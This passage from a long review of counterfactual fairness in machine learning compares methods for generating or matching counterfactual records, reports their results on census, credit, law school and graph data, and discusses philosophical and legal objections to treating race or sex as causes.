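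Zuo and colleagues tested their method with sex as the sensitive attribute, on the law school data and on census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used a neural network to learn the equations and measured unfairness by the total effect, the average difference between the prediction for a person and for that person's counterfactual.

| Method | Census: accuracy | Census: total effect | Law school: squared error | Law school: total effect |
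|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.4% | 0.234 | 0.866 | 0.135 |
| Only variables that sex does not affect | 76.0% | 0 | 0.890 | 0 |
| Pairing penalty | 78.8% | 0.087 | 0.862 | 0.104 |
| Counterfactually Fair Representation | 79.5% | 0.013 | 0.869 | 0.066 |

On the census data, the method was fairer and more accurate than the pairing penalty. But Zuo and colleagues had proved that the total effect would be zero, and on the law school data it was still about half its uncorrected size. With a different network as the generator, the total effect was 0.108, slightly worse than the pairing penalty's 0.099. This is probably because the proof assumes that the counterfactual of a counterfactual is the original record. If a learned generator turns 0.5 into 1.5 but turns 1.5 back into 0.7, the two versions have different averages.

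Another option is to average the predictions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, take an ordinary model f, fair or not, and compute

fair prediction = P(A = a) × f(x, a) + P(A = a′) × f(x′, a′),

where x′ is the person's record under the other value a′. If 60% of applicants are women and f simply returns the test score, our applicant gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9, and as a man she would get the same. Zhou and colleagues prove that when f is the most accurate predictor possible, this weighted average is the most accurate of all counterfactually fair ones. The proof assumes that the background factors are independent of the attribute and that a person's record and attribute together determine them exactly.

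They also work out what fairness has to cost. For squared error, the unavoidable increase is

Var(A) × E[(difference the attribute makes to the outcome, for people with the same U)²].

In the red car example, the accident rate depends only on aggression, so the difference is zero and fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. If half the applicants were women and being a man raised the true outcome by one point at every level of U, the loss would be 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The law school equations also imply a loss, because in them race affects first-year grades even among students with equal knowledge. If those equations are right, no training method could have made the predictions counterfactually fair without losing some accuracy.

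Zhou and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect counterfactuals. If the generated record is never further than ε from the true one, and the prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the record, then the total effect is at most L × ε. For example, if the generator gets a test score wrong by at most 0.2 points, and the prediction changes by at most half a point per point of score, the average gap is at most 0.1 points. But nobody can measure ε, because nobody observes the true counterfactual. Anderson and colleagues, who used a language model to write their counterfactual records, say that whether their correction works depends on the causal model they assumed.

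In 2026 Guldogan and colleagues extended the averaging idea from single forecasts to ranges. A university might want a range of first-year grades that contains the true grade for 90% of applicants. The usual procedure, conformal prediction, measures a model's errors on past students and makes the range wide enough to have included the true grade for 90% of those students. Guldogan and colleagues calculate the error of each candidate grade for the real record and for its counterfactual, average the two, and build the range from the averages. On the law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute, the ordinary ranges for a student and the counterfactual version differed by 0.405 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Averaging reduced this difference to zero but widened the ranges from an average of 2.85 grade points to 3.11. The underlying forecast remains as unfair as before,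 so the method protects an applicant only if the university bases its decision on the range.

Adding random noise to the counterfactuals raised the difference only to 0.029. On artificial data, the difference rose to 0.118, compared with 0.713 for ordinary ranges. Random noise is a mild test, however, because a wrong equation shifts everyone in a group in the same direction, as it did for our applicant.

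### Learning the counterfactual from data

Writing an equation for every feature in a large dataset is impractical, so researchers usually use an autoencoder instead. An encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers called the latent code, which stands in for the background factors U. A decoder rebuilds the record from the code and the sensitive attribute. After training, the researcher encodes a woman's record, decodes it with the sensitive attribute set to male, and uses the output as her propagated counterfactual.

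The main danger is that information about the attribute leaks into the code. If the code for our applicant stored her score of 0.5, the decoder could rebuild it without using her sex and would return 0.5 for a man as well. The supposed propagated counterfactual would be a direct flip. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, prevent this with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the attribute from the code while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Earlier methods compared the codes of different groups, which is difficult for continuous attributes such as age or weight. An adversary avoids this difficulty because it does not require groups. Once the generator is ready, Grari and colleagues use its counterfactuals in a pairing penalty.

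*DualFair*, the contrastive method of Han and colleagues, uses a generator of this type and adds a double-flip check. The generator turns a woman's record into a man's and back, and training penalises any difference between the result and the original. Our applicant's score should go from 0.5 to 1.5 and return to 0.5. This check guards against the inconsistency that probably made the guarantee fail in Zuo and colleagues' experiment. It cannot show that 1.5 was the right score, since a generator that added two points and then subtracted them would also pass.

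Han and colleagues then train a separate network to produce embeddings, using these counterfactuals as positives and people from the same group as negatives. Negatives from the other group could train the network to move the embeddings of women and men apart. Many contrastive methods scale every embedding to the same length, but Han and colleagues let the length vary and push it towards the same distribution in every group. A predictor that later uses the embeddings might otherwise infer a person's group from their length.

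A network could satisfy these requirements with embeddings that contain little information about anyone, so Han and colleagues add a technique called self-distillation. They replace half of a person's non-sensitive features with somebody else's. One branch of the network receives the altered record and learns to predict the embedding that the other branch produces from the original. To prevent both branches from producing the same embedding for every record, training adjusts only the predicting branch in response to its errors.

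The DualFair paper compares its method with six others for learning fair embeddings, on six datasets about income, credit, reoffending, law school admission, school grades and crime rates. DualFair had the smallest average gap between a person and their counterfactual version on four of the six datasets. Its average rank over fairness and predictive performance was 2.6, and the next best method's was 3.9.

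Han and colleagues also trained a much simpler baseline, a logistic regression, on the original records plus generated counterfactuals. It did better on counterfactual fairness. The table shows the results for the four classification datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | Regression with copies: AUROC | Regression with copies: gap | DualFair: AUROC | DualFair: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
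| Income | 0.902 | 0.057 | 0.800 | 0.064 |
| Credit | 0.725 | 0.142 | 0.729 | 0.145 |
| Reoffending | 0.732 | 0.029 | 0.724 | 0.041 |
| Law school | 0.851 | 0.033 | 0.779 | 0.036 |

The regression had the smaller gap every time and a higher AUROC on three of the four datasets. The comparison is a little unfair to DualFair, which learns its embeddings without information about the prediction task. DualFair also does more for demographic parity. On the income data, the rates of positive predictions for women and men differed by 0.029 with DualFair and 0.161 with the regression. But these results give little reason to prefer DualFair if someone already knows the task and cares only about counterfactual fairness.

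On the income data, removing self-distillation from DualFair lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77 and slightly reduced both kinds of unfairness, so distillation preserves information but makes the results slightly less fair. Training with self-distillation alone gave a group difference of 0.12 and a counterfactual gap of 0.08. Adding the negatives cut the group difference to 0.04 but left the counterfactual gap unchanged, so the positive pairs narrowed that gap in the full model.

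Han and colleagues checked the generated records by training a model on counterfactuals alone and testing it on real people. On the income data, it reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on real records. The generated records are evidently realistic, but a realistic record can still be the wrong counterfactual for a particular woman. In the pair that Han and colleagues print, the woman's age changes, although being a man would not have made her older or younger. The generator has no information about causes, so it changes whatever differs between the women and men in the dataset. Zuo and colleagues, using the same census data, treated age as unaffected by sex and kept it fixed.

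A causal graph, meaning a diagram of which variables affect which, can rule out such changes. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) start from a graph and train a separate network for each variable, with only that variable's causes and background factors as inputs. If the graph has no path from sex to age, flipping sex cannot change age. Even with the right graph, many sets of equations may fit the same data and give different counterfactuals. Kher and colleagues choose among them by preferring counterfactuals that stay close to the real record. They found that this produced more intuitive results, but they chose this preference rather than learning it from the data. Taken to an extreme, it would change only the sensitive attribute, as the direct flip does.

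Kher and colleagues also object to the usual penalty on differences between individual paired predictions. The 2017 definition compares whole distributions of predictions, and this penalty is only a proxy for that comparison, so they penalise the distance between the two distributions instead. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, likewise learn a distribution for the features that the attribute affects, and prove that their penalty on the resulting predictions is effective in ensuring counterfactual fairness.

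A counterfactual also depends on which background factors stay fixed when the attribute changes. A student distracted from her homework by a noisy neighbour might not have had that neighbour if she were a man. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats such disturbances as chance and redraws them. The method recovers a stable trait V from the record, changes the attribute, and draws new features from the distribution for people with that V and the new attribute. The student therefore has many possible counterparts, and they don't inherit her particular disturbances. Under this reading, a predictor is counterfactually fair when it satisfies demographic parity among people who share the same V.

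### Networks of people

In a graph, the attribute can affect a prediction through other people as well. *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant whose race may have influenced where she lives and whom she knows. A graph network uses her contacts' data to assess her, so their race can affect her loan too. NIFTY, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, flips the recorded attribute and keeps every other feature and link, which makes sense only if the attribute doesn't affect them.

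Ma and colleagues call their alternative GEAR. For each person, it selects a small neighbourhood of the most influential nodes, 20 in most experiments. An autoencoder with an adversary learns codes that do not reveal the neighbourhood's mix of groups, and generates two types of counterfactual. One changes the person's own attribute, and the other the attributes of randomly chosen neighbours. In both, the features and links can change in response. Training penalises the distance between the person's embedding in the original neighbourhood and in the generated ones. GEAR needs no hand-written equations, but it assumes that nothing in the data causes the sensitive attribute and that people outside the neighbourhood have little influence on that person.

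To measure fairness, Ma and colleagues set the attribute to one value for none, half or all of the people in a graph, updated what the attribute affects, and counted how many predictions changed. The table compares an ordinary network called GraphSAGE, the same network with NIFTY, and GEAR.

| Graph | No correction | NIFTY | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 17.2% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| Defendants, by race | 8.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
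| Credit clients, by age | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

GEAR's accuracy on the defendants was 85.2%, close to the uncorrected network's 85.4% and above NIFTY's 82.3%. The artificial data give the clearest evidence that training on direct flips can fail when the attribute affects other parts of the data. With a different underlying network, NIFTY raised the share of changed predictions from 10.1% to 20.8%. But Ma and colleagues wrote the equations for those data and included exactly the effects on features, links and neighbours that GEAR accounts for and NIFTY does not.

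NIFTY did nearly as well as GEAR on the real graphs, where the true equations are unknown. The counterfactuals for these graphs came from a simple fitted model that shifted each person's features by the average difference between groups and then redrew the links. Ma and colleagues report that other models gave generally consistent results.

### Working without a given causal model

A researcher who writes the equations or draws the graph can get them wrong. Ma, Zhang and Guo show how this affects a pairing penalty. Suppose race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the kind of car a person buys:

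education = A + U + noise, salary = education + noise, car = salary + noise.

A model predicts salary as w₁ × education + w₂ × car + w₃ × A, where A is race. Raising A by 1 raises education, salary and car by 1 each, so the correct pairing penalty is |w₁ + w₂ + w₃|. Now suppose the researcher mistakenly believes that the car affects the salary, when the salary actually affects the car. In the researcher's causal model, race has no effect on the car, so the penalty becomes |w₁ + w₃|. This penalty does not include w₂, so race again affects the predictions through the car.

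A test on artificial data measured the effect of reversing an arrow in the causal model. With the correct model, a predictor based on background factors had an error of 1.34, and the distance between its predictions under different values of the attribute was 3.07. With the arrow reversed, the error fell to 1.30 and the distance rose to 3.79. A researcher who chose between the two models by predictive accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

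Ma and colleagues designed CLAIRE to work without a given causal model. An autoencoder generates the counterfactuals, and a penalty draws each person's embedding towards those of their counterfactual versions. A second penalty discourages the use of features whose relation to the outcome differs between groups. It is meant to exclude features like the car, which predict salary without causing it. CLAIRE still assumes that nothing causes the sensitive attribute, and that any feature that directly affects the outcome does so in the same way in every group. The second assumption would fail if, for example, employers paid one racial group less for the same education.

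On the artificial data, CLAIRE reduced the distance to about 2.6, with an error of 1.31 to 1.32. It did better on real data, with race as the sensitive attribute. For the law students, its error was about 0.91, the same as a blind model's, but the distance between counterfactual predictions was 0.02 rather than 10.1. On census records, it predicted income with 78% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for the predictor based on the background factors of an assumed causal model. Predicting the same answer for everyone also gives 74.5%.

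Ma and colleagues accept that, in principle, no method can achieve counterfactual fairness without a causal model. They needed one to produce the counterfactuals for these real-data tests, and for the law students they treated Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model as the true causal model.

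## The case for pairing real people instead

Direct flips and propagated counterfactuals both produce invented records, which may not describe any real person. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021), De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues give the example of a typical man who imagines himself as a woman, changes nothing else, and becomes a very untypical woman, 190 cm tall. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* raises the same objection to flipping an applicant's race but keeping the zip code, since segregation has made the two correlated. A model may have seen almost no such records in training, so its output for one is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

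Counterfactuals generated by a network can be unrealistic too. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, point out that the network has no true counterfactuals to learn from. They propose searching the training data for a similar person instead. If a college rejected a woman, for example, they would find a man with a similar background and compare the two. Matching methods differ mainly in how much the two people in a pair must have in common.

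### Partners with the same outcome

FairContrast, the contrastive method of Tayebi and colleagues, pairs people in census data using only their sex and income bracket. It pairs each man who earns more than $50,000 with a randomly chosen woman who also earns more than $50,000, and everyone else with someone of their own sex and income bracket. Training pulls partners' embeddings together, so high-earning men and women end up in the same region of the space and a classifier is less likely to separate them.

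Tayebi and colleagues also trained the same framework on direct flips. In the table, the gap is the difference in the rate of favourable predictions between women and men in the income data, and between people under and over 25 in the credit data.

| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: gap | Credit: accuracy | Credit: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.5% | 0.186 | 78.5% | 0.313 |
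| Direct flips | 84.5% | 0.164 | 78.0% | 0.066 |
| FairContrast | 84.4% | 0.026 | 78.0% | 0.010 |

These are large improvements with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap measures demographic parity, which direct flips are not designed to improve. Two people paired in FairContrast may share nothing except an income bracket, so the results don't show whether the model would treat a particular man the same way if he were a woman. Tayebi and colleagues accept that their method does not address individual fairness.

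Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement*, also require the same label and a different sensitive attribute, and allow the partner to be either a real record or a generated one. Their method, FarconVAE, splits each embedding into a part s for the sensitive attribute and a part n for everything else. With n′ and s′ for the partner's parts and D for a measure of how far apart two parts are, one version of the loss for a pair is

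D(n, n′) + 1/(1 + D(s, s′)) + 1/(1 + D(n, s)) + 1/(1 + D(n′, s′)).

The first term shrinks as the partners' n parts come together. The other three shrink as the sensitive parts move away from each other and from the n parts. The classifier then uses only n.

One test of FarconVAE used photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions. The task was to recognise the person, with lighting as the sensitive attribute. Two photographs with the same label and different lighting show the same person, so a matched pair is a true counterfactual pair, or close to it. FarconVAE recognised 91% of the faces, and a second classifier predicted the lighting from n correctly 20% of the time, which is chance. On the census data, the second classifier predicted sex correctly 67% of the time, about what it would get by always answering "man", since roughly two-thirds of the records are men's. The method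 hid the attribute well in both cases, but a shared label in the census data means only that two people's incomes are on the same side of $50,000, so a matched pair there may not be close to a counterfactual one.

### The nearest record

For each person in a graph, CAF, the method of Guo and colleagues, searches among people with the same label and the other value of the sensitive attribute, and keeps the ten whose embeddings are nearest. It compares embeddings because comparing two people's whole neighbourhoods would take too long. Most people in these graphs have no known label, so Guo and colleagues first train an ordinary network and use its predictions to fill in the missing labels. They repeat the search every ten rounds of training, as the embeddings change.

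CAF also splits the embedding in two. It uses the ten partners to train the prediction part to stay the same when the attribute differs. It uses another ten people, who share the person's attribute but have a different label, to train the sensitive part to stay the same when the label differs. A further loss term requires the two parts together to predict who is linked to whom, which discourages the network from discarding information.

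The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between groups' rates of positive predictions for an ordinary GraphSAGE network, NIFTY (which trains on direct flips), GEAR (which generates propagated counterfactuals) and CAF.

| Graph | No correction | NIFTY | GEAR | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank clients, by sex | 23.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Defendants, by race | 8.6 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
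| Credit clients, by age | 10.9 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 8.6 |

Guo and colleagues ranked eight methods on two measures of group fairness and two of predictive performance. CAF had the best average rank, 1.75, followed by NIFTY at 3.83. CAF's AUROC was lower than the uncorrected network's on two graphs (71.9% against 74.5% for the German clients) and slightly higher on the graph of defendants.

None of this measures counterfactual fairness, because nobody knows the true counterfactuals of real clients and defendants. To measure it, Guo and colleagues generated an artificial graph of 2,000 people. CAF reduced the measured counterfactual unfairness from 11.8 to 7.1, but only to 10.4 without the part of the loss that uses matched pairs. CAF's partners were also closer to the true counterfactuals than the versions NIFTY and GEAR produced. But Guo and colleagues drew the labels independently of the sensitive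 attribute, which CAF assumes when it looks for partners with the same label. GEAR had similarly beaten NIFTY on data generated by GEAR's own designers.

Some people have no close match to pair with. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* describes a social network of 66,569 people in which region is the sensitive attribute and 46,134 people had no contact from the other region. The method, Fair-ICD, replaces a link between two people from the same region with a link to the second person's nearest match from the other region. This reduced the number of people without such a contact to 8,183. Because good matches are sometimes missing, Fair-ICD also trains a small network to estimate what a mixed neighbourhood would look like, so it still relies partly on invented data. Combined with an adversary, these steps reduced one standard network's gap between regions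 from 3.75 to 0.67 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* lets experts decide what the partners must share. An applicant with record x, outcome y and attribute a gets the partner

arg min ‖x_F − x_{i,F}‖ over all records i with yᵢ = y and aᵢ = 1 − a,

where F is a list of financial features such as income and debt, rescaled so that none dominates. If even the nearest record is too far away, the applicant stays unmatched. Training then compares the reasons for the two predictions, meaning how much each feature moved the prediction away from that for a baseline record. Both partners need the same baseline. Suppose one earns $60,000 and the other $62,000, and their groups average $50,000 and $55,000. Measured against separate averages, income counts for 10 and 7, even if the model treats it identically. Measured against $50,000 for both, it counts for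 10 and 12, which reflects only the real difference in income.

The resulting score ranges from 0, when features count in the same proportions for both partners, to 1, when they count in opposite directions. Adding it to the training loss, along with a penalty on differences in error rates, cut the average score from 0.56 to 0.21 on German credit records, from 0.48 to 0.08 on census records, and from 0.36 to 0.16 on 2024 American mortgage records. The F1 score, a common measure of classification quality, fell by about 0.01 to 0.02.

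A method that trains on a score should improve it, and this score also reflects poor matches. In an artificial dataset where the outcome depended only on financial features, and those features were distributed alike in both groups, an ordinary network still scored 0.29. Training on the score lowered it only to 0.275. The study concluded that the ordinary network treated 39% of the people with hidden bias. With ten financial features to match on, some of this apparent bias probably reflects only differences between the matched people.

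### Pairing whole groups

If each woman is paired with her nearest man, several women may share one man and other men may have no partner. Optimal transport instead pairs the two groups as a whole, making the total distance as small as possible. De Lara and colleagues compare it to moving one pile of sand into the shape of another, with a plan for where each grain goes. Suppose three women score −1, 0 and 1 on a test and three men score 0, 1 and 2. Two of the women have an exact match, but using both matches pairs −1 with 2, and the total squared distance is 9. Pairing each woman with the man one point above her reduces the total to 3. When the groups are the same size, each person gets one partner, as Kim, Kong and colleagues explain in *Fairness Through Matching* (2025), and when the sizes differ, a person's weight can be divided among several partners. *Optimal Transport on Categorical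 Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) calls the man found this way a woman's "mutatis mutandis male counterpart", Latin for "with the necessary changes made".

### A similar person or the same person

In the earlier example, where X = A + U, the man whose test score is closest to our applicant's is a real person with the same sex and score as her direct flip. He also scores 0.5, but his U is −0.5 and hers is 0.5.

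Training on such a pair can penalise a fair model. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues consider a predictor that depends only on U. If it returns U, our applicant gets 0.5 and would also have got 0.5 as a man, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But her matched partner gets −0.5, so a test on matched pairs would show a gap of one point, and a pairing penalty would push the model away from the fair rule.

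Requiring both people in a pair to have the same label helps if the label is sound. Suppose the label records whether U is above zero, as our applicant's is. Men with that label all score above 1, so the nearest man has a score just over 1 and a U just over 0. His U is still half a point below hers, but closer than before. If the label instead records whether the test score is above zero, it reflects the men's advantage, and the man with a score of 0.5 and a U of −0.5 can be paired with her again.

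Optimal transport gets this example right. It pairs every woman with a man one point above her, so our applicant's partner scores 1.5, the same as her propagated counterfactual. De Lara and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same counterfactuals for a class of causal models that includes linear additive ones like X = A + U.

Defenders of matching can reply that nobody knows whether X = A + U is right. Kusner and colleagues say that such equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. Suppose women's scores follow X = U and men's follow X = 1 − U. Since U is spread evenly around zero, the data would look the same as under X = A + U. Yet our applicant would have scored 0.5 as a man, so the matched man would have the right record and optimal transport would produce the wrong one. It is odd for the same trait to help women and hurt men, but *Counterfactually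 Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses artificial data of this kind, where counterfactual fairness requires matching high scores in one group with low scores in the other.

Building a matched pair doesn't require choosing between these equations, and anyone can read both files. But matched pairs support a weaker claim. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* says of its own pairs, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity". They can show whether a model treats similar people alike, which is individual fairness, but not what would have happened to one of those people with a different race or sex.

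### Choosing what to match on

Pairing real people still requires someone to decide what makes two people similar. Kusner and colleagues criticize individual fairness for offering no unified way to define similarity. In the credit study, a feature counts as financial if it reflects the ability to repay, the law permits its use and it is not a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Experts can disagree about how to apply those tests. The study lists age as a financial feature in the German credit records, while Tayebi and colleagues treat it as the sensitive attribute in the same dataset.

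The study also names length of employment as a typical financial feature. If pairs were matched on it, the woman who spent five years at home with her children would be paired with a man who has a similarly short work history. A model that rejected both would look consistent, just as it did under the direct flip. Leaving length of employment out of the matching would avoid this, but she might then be paired with a man who has a much steadier income, and a lender could reasonably object that the two are not comparable.

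Labels raise the same problem. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* acknowledges that lenders see repayment only for the applicants they approved. In Kusner and colleagues' policing example, a clean record may only mean that nobody caught the person. Two people with clean records, one from a heavily policed area and one from a lightly policed area, may have behaved quite differently, but matching them on that label teaches the model to treat them as equivalent.

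Leaving the outcome out when pairing people has a drawback too. Kim and colleagues trained models to give similar predictions to people paired by optimal transport, measuring distance first by features alone and then by features and outcome together. Including the outcome gave better predictions and more equal error rates between groups, but leaving it out gave fairer results within smaller subsets of people.

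## The case against asking what a person would be with another race or sex

Direct flips and propagated counterfactuals both assume that it makes sense to ask how a model would have treated a woman had she been a man. Matched pairs avoid this question, but only by making a weaker claim. Several statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars think the question is confused, because a person's race or sex could not change while the person and everything else stayed the same. If they are right, a pairing penalty may be training a model to make similar predictions for a person and for a copy that represents nobody.

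### Attributes and treatments

The statistician Paul Holland raised the best-known form of the objection in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out his reasoning before giving her own. It runs as follows:

1. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between what happens to her with the treatment and what would happen to her without it.
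2. A treatment must therefore be something that the same person could either receive or not receive.
3. Race is an attribute, and a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person.
4. Race therefore has no effects in this sense. Statements that call it a cause only report an association between race and outcomes in a population.

A bank cannot assign an applicant's race the way a doctor can give or withhold a drug. The counterfactual also depends on when the race changes. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up and got a $50,000 loan from a bank without collateral or identification. The make-up changed only how he looked that day, which resembles a direct flip. Kohler-Hausmann points out that if Murphy had been white from birth, he would have had a different life, so his education, speech and humour might have been different too. That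 case resembles a propagated counterfactual.

The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused defining an effect with measuring it, since we can define effects that we have no means of measuring. Judea Pearl, whose three steps Kusner and colleagues adopted, agrees. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he calls the slogan "no causation without manipulation" a dogma that has stopped researchers from describing race and sex as causes. Clark and Madelyn Glymour defend that description in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*, and discuss when it would be correct even for someone who, like Holland, reserves the word "cause" for interventions or events.

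*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) repeats the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's comparison with smoking. Researchers are not allowed to force people to smoke, but they can estimate what smoking does, even to people who would have been very different if they had never smoked.

These replies answer the practical objection, and they mainly help the propagated counterfactual, which supposes a different attribute from the start and works out the consequences. But they require very little for someone to count as the same person. In the example where X = A + U, the model describes our applicant and the man she would have been as sharing only the background factors U. Someone who thinks that upbringing and experience make people who they are could say that this man is a different person, such as a brother she might have had.

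### A trait or a social position

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that practical limits on manipulation do not settle the matter. Her objection concerns what race is:

1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher needs two candidates who are identical except for race.
2. Race in the United States is more than skin colour or another bodily sign. It is a system of social relations and meanings that slavery, immigration law and segregation helped create.
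3. This system affects both the life a person has led and how other people interpret her credentials.
4. Two candidates can therefore be identical except for race only if "race" means the bodily sign alone, as if it were freckles.
5. Discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of what race means in society, so measuring the effect of the sign alone cannot define it.

She compares the task to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. Anyone who tried to isolate that effect by removing each country's history, institutions, language and culture would have nothing left to compare.

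She considers name-swapping audits valuable, but in her view they do not isolate the effect of race. They provide evidence of discrimination because we have already made the moral judgement that Black and white applicants with the same credentials should get the same response.

Kohler-Hausmann's concern is partly about what happens in court. In a series of American police stings, agents recruited people to rob drug stash houses that didn't exist. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases in one New York district was white. In 2015 a judge still refused to order the government to disclose more about how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants had not identified comparable white people whom agents had passed over. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, warns that segregation can make comparable groups hard to find. A test that requires such groups may then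 fail where racial inequality is greatest, and matched training pairs have the same weakness.

The blog post *Beneath Every Application of Causal Inference to ML Lies a Ridiculously Hard Social Science Problem* (2023) applies her argument to machine learning. It criticises the test in the 1996 court ruling on employment discrimination for reducing race to skin colour.

### Perceived race and its components

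One reply, proposed by James Greiner and Donald Rubin in 2011, is to study the effect of perceived race. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it, for example by changing the name on a résumé. Everything that happened before the employer formed that belief stays fixed.

Kohler-Hausmann shows why the timing matters with a case about traffic stops in North Carolina. An expert analysed 20,059 stop forms to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers differently. The judge objected that the expert had not controlled for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the police. But an officer observes that behaviour after seeing the driver, so his record of it may already reflect bias. Controlling for it could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

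Greiner and Rubin's approach suits the direct flip. If a model's input has a column for race, changing that column changes everything the model receives about race as such. The approach also requires that every decision-maker have the same idea of "Black" and "white", and that it make no difference how they learn an applicant's race. People rarely meet these conditions, but a developer who runs one model twice can meet both.

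The flip also addresses part of Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Suppose a model counts a five-year career gap more heavily against women than against men. Flipping the recorded sex changes how the gap affects the score, which reveals the unequal treatment. The flip doesn't isolate sex from its social meaning, but a developer who wants equal scores may not need it to.

This reply leaves out events before the decision. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". If boys received coaching for the test and our applicant did not, her score of 0.5 is not adjusted. The reply therefore cannot support the propagated counterfactual, which is meant to correct for such events.

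Using perceived race also works less well when the model has no column for race and only receives features such as names, schools and addresses. Mossé and colleagues object that perceiving someone's race is bound up with perceiving these features, so the original problem returns. Research they cite suggests that a name alone can change how people interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most of the literature now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Researchers commonly equate this with the legal concept of disparate treatment, so a mistake about what they are measuring could determine whether a claim succeeds in court.

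Garg and colleagues avoid the question of perceived race by saying that they change words rather than people. This fully defends swapping "gay" for "straight" in a comment, but it means the swaps can't support any conclusion about how the classifier treats the people who write comments. A classifier could pass every swap and still penalise comments written in a dialect, because those comments need not contain any of the swapped words.

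Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) propose treating race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes a person's name, neighbourhood and dialect, some of which an experimenter can change separately. Kusner and colleagues defend their definition in a similar way, by treating an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions.

This can answer the objection for both kinds of copy. A direct flip changes one component, such as the name, and a propagated counterfactual can also be read as a question about components. Suppose the point that men gain in our example comes entirely from coaching. Asking what our applicant would have scored as a man then means asking what she would have scored with coaching. A school could have tested that by coaching some girls, without anyone having to imagine the applicant as a man.

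The answer is still 1.5, but the claim is now about coaching rather than sex. If coaching explained only half of the difference and biased marking explained the rest, changing the coaching alone would give her 1.0. A researcher has to identify all the relevant components, and someone has to decide which of them matter for fairness. Accepting this reply means giving up the idea of a single effect of race or sex.

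Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle metaphor assumes each component would have the same effect whatever happened to the others. She makes the same criticism of the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, who interpret part of the racial gap in health as what would remain if Black families had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as white families. She asks why race would affect health in the same way in a society that had changed so much. This is a serious problem for predicting the results of a large reform, but a smaller one for assessing a single applicant, since coaching one girl hardly changes what it means to be a girl.

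### When the supposed effects are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a more fundamental criticism of causal diagrams. Pearl used such a diagram to analyse graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women applied more often than men to the more competitive departments. One arrow runs from sex to choice of department, and others run from sex and department to admission. The argument against it is:

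1. Each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which a researcher can change, at least in theory, without changing the others. This requirement is called modularity.
2. The arrow from sex to department therefore treats sex as one thing and the different choices of women and men as another.
3. But those patterns are part of what being a woman or a man means in our society. Mathematics, for example, counts as a male subject.
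4. Changing the patterns therefore changes the social category itself, so the mechanisms are not separate and the diagram misrepresents sex.

They use religion to illustrate the difference between causing something and making it what it is. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility help make Catholicism the religion it is, but a diagram might show them as effects of being Catholic. If separate mechanisms produced these effects, all Catholics could replace Mass with a Saturday service at a temple without otherwise changing Catholicism.

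They use attached earlobes to explain why this matters morally. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but the trait has no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them could become the kind of discrimination we worry about with sex. The "effects" that a researcher removes to isolate sex are therefore part of what makes sex discrimination wrong.

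Hu and Kohler-Hausmann weaken the case against counterfactual fairness by conceding that we can easily imagine an individual Catholic who rejects the Pope and never goes to Mass, because her choices do not change Catholicism. Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals. We ask how the model would have treated our applicant as a man in the society we actually have, where boys get the coaching. Even when a dataset contains a flipped copy of every person, each copy represents a change to that person alone, not to everyone at once.

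On that reading, the propagated counterfactual is still defensible, because coaching changes along with the attribute whether it is an effect of being male or part of what being male means. Our applicant's score becomes 1.5 in either case. But the researcher can no longer claim to have isolated sex as a cause. The direct flip is harder to defend as a change of sex, because it leaves most of what makes up the category unchanged.

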